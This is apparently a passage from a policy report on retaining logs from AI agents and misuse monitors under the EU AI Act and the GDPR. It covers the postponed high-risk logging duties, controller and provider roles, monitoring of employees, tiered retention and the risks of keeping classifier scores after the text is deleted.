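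The nearest precedent is a 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found their role largely symbolic. A provider that has an employee approve thousands of bans without reading the cases could face the same objection. However, drivers depend on Uber for income, and many chatbot users would find it harder to show an equally serious effect.

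The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it in deciding whether to make a contract. By the same reasoning, a provider might be responsible for an automated safety score if a customer used it almost automatically to dismiss an employee.

### Six months for high-risk systems

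The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period only for logs of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record relevant events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor performance. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

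High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Agents that fix website code and monitors that only look for misuse usually aren't, but a monitor could become high-risk if an employer began using it to evaluate employees' performance and behaviour.

None of these logging duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes this amendment as the first substantive change to the Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms. The trade body Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

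Until then, a company can't justify a six-month log by claiming that Articles 19 and 26 already require it. It can prepare for those requirements, but it needs another legal basis for the personal data it stores.

### Who has to keep the log

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a hospital uses it to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system and the hospital is the deployer. Each has to keep the logs it controls. The model company has other duties under the Act, but supplying the model doesn't make it the provider of the recruitment system.

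The software firm can therefore use a model with zero data retention and still meet the logging rule by recording events in its own system. It can't rely on the model company's abuse logs, which it can't normally read and which may be deleted after 30 days.

The GDPR instead divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital would usually be the controller for the applications, with the software firm as its processor. The model company may also be a processor when it answers a prompt. If it has its own reasons for searching the prompts for misuse, it probably becomes a controller for that search and has to justify its own retention period.

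### When an applicant asks for deletion

Suppose the logging rules already applied and a rejected applicant asked the hospital to delete everything after two months. Article 17 of the GDPR lets the hospital keep what a legal duty requires it to keep, and the AI Act requires it to keep logs for at least six months. But the Act makes this minimum subject to other laws, especially data protection law. The hospital can't use the rule to justify keeping every document in the application.

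The two laws are easier to reconcile if the hospital separates the event log from the content. The log might contain the time, the system version, an application number, the ranking and the person who checked it. The hospital could keep these entries for six months and delete the CV and the agent's transcript sooner, unless it needs them for something else, such as a discrimination claim. After six months, the AI Act's minimum would no longer be a reason to keep the log.

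France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave similar advice about security logs in 2021. It recommends that companies keep them for six months to a year in most cases, or longer if a legal duty or a particular risk justifies it, and not use them for unrelated purposes. The AI Act's six-month minimum is within this range, so a company can often satisfy both with one period. However, the CNIL wrote its advice for records of who used a computer system and when, and a full agent transcript reveals far more.

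### Records of employees

A company that stores its own misuse record also has a searchable history of what its staff asked an AI. A manager could use that history to find out who is looking for another job. The GDPR's purpose limitation restricts this kind of reuse, and Article 88 lets EU countries add stricter rules for employment.

Advance warning is particularly important. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. An employer that reads prompts should tell staff beforehand how far its monitoring goes and check whether something less intrusive would be enough.

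National rules can also restrict retention and monitoring. Italy's data protection authority advised in 2024 that employers should normally keep email metadata, such as senders and times, for no more than 21 days. If the authority treated AI prompts the same way, the 30-day record for Mythos-class models would need a special justification. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

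Article 26(7) of the AI Act will also require employers to inform employees and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty is among the rules postponed until December 2027.

### Keeping suspicious sessions longer

Tiered retention keeps each type of record for a different length of time. Under its consumer policy, for example, Anthropic keeps flagged chats and their scores longer than chats the user deletes. Tiered retention stores far less than keeping everything for two years, but the monitor's false alarms add to the records kept for the longer period.

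In the earlier illustration, the monitor flagged about 147,000 harmless sessions a day. If the provider kept every one for two years, it would hold about 107 million. If a stronger model first removed 99% of the false alarms, the total would be about 1.1 million. A good policy would reduce this further by deleting flagged sessions once a reviewer clears them, unless an appeal or investigation is still open.

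A provider can also freeze one account's records when it has serious reason to suspect misuse. European telecommunications law offers some support. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required companies to keep everyone's connection data for at least six months. It has since accepted orders to preserve particular data in investigations of serious crime. These judgments concern data that governments force companies to keep, so they are only an analogy for a provider's own monitoring.

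Neither tiers nor a freeze helps with sessions that nobody suspects until the usual retention period is over. The false police tip was probably such a case. A provider could keep a small random sample for longer to learn what it is missing. If the illustrative service kept one session in a thousand for six months, it would have about 1.8 million sessions, of which around 18 would be harmful. That might reveal a new type of misuse, but it wouldn't be enough to trace most campaigns. The sample would also be almost entirely innocent people's conversations, so the provider would need a good reason to keep it instead of running its own tests.

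### Deleting the text and keeping the score

A thief or a court learns much less from a score than from a transcript. But under Anthropic's maximum retention periods, a score can be kept five years longer than the text. If someone contests the score in year four, a reviewer may no longer be able to check whether the classifier wrongly flagged a novel as a threat.

This is also a problem under the GDPR, because Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and Article 16 lets people have mistakes corrected. A provider can reduce the problem by telling users about a serious flag while the text still exists and by recording the outcome of any review. It could also delete unconfirmed classifier scores along with the text, since long retention is easier to defend for a confirmed ban than for an unconfirmed score.

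Replacing names with pseudonyms makes stolen records harder to connect to people. Under the GDPR, the data is still personal for a company that holds the key linking pseudonyms to names. Deleting the key protects people better, but the monitor can then no longer add later sessions to the same history. It can also prevent users from finding and deleting their own data, as with Google's reviewed chats. Article 11 allows this, since it doesn't require a company to identify people just so they can exercise their rights. Pseudonyms work best for scores and event logs, because the text of a conversation often identifies the person anyway.

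Logging access to transcripts addresses misuse by staff. If employees have to record a reason before they open a transcript, an auditor can check whether transcripts kept for security are being used for personnel decisions. The access log offers little protection against a thief who copies the storage directly, and none against a valid court order. It can also contain sensitive information, since an entry showing that the self-harm team opened someone's chats reveals something about that person even without the chats. The access log therefore needs its own retention period, long enough for an audit and for the user to complain.
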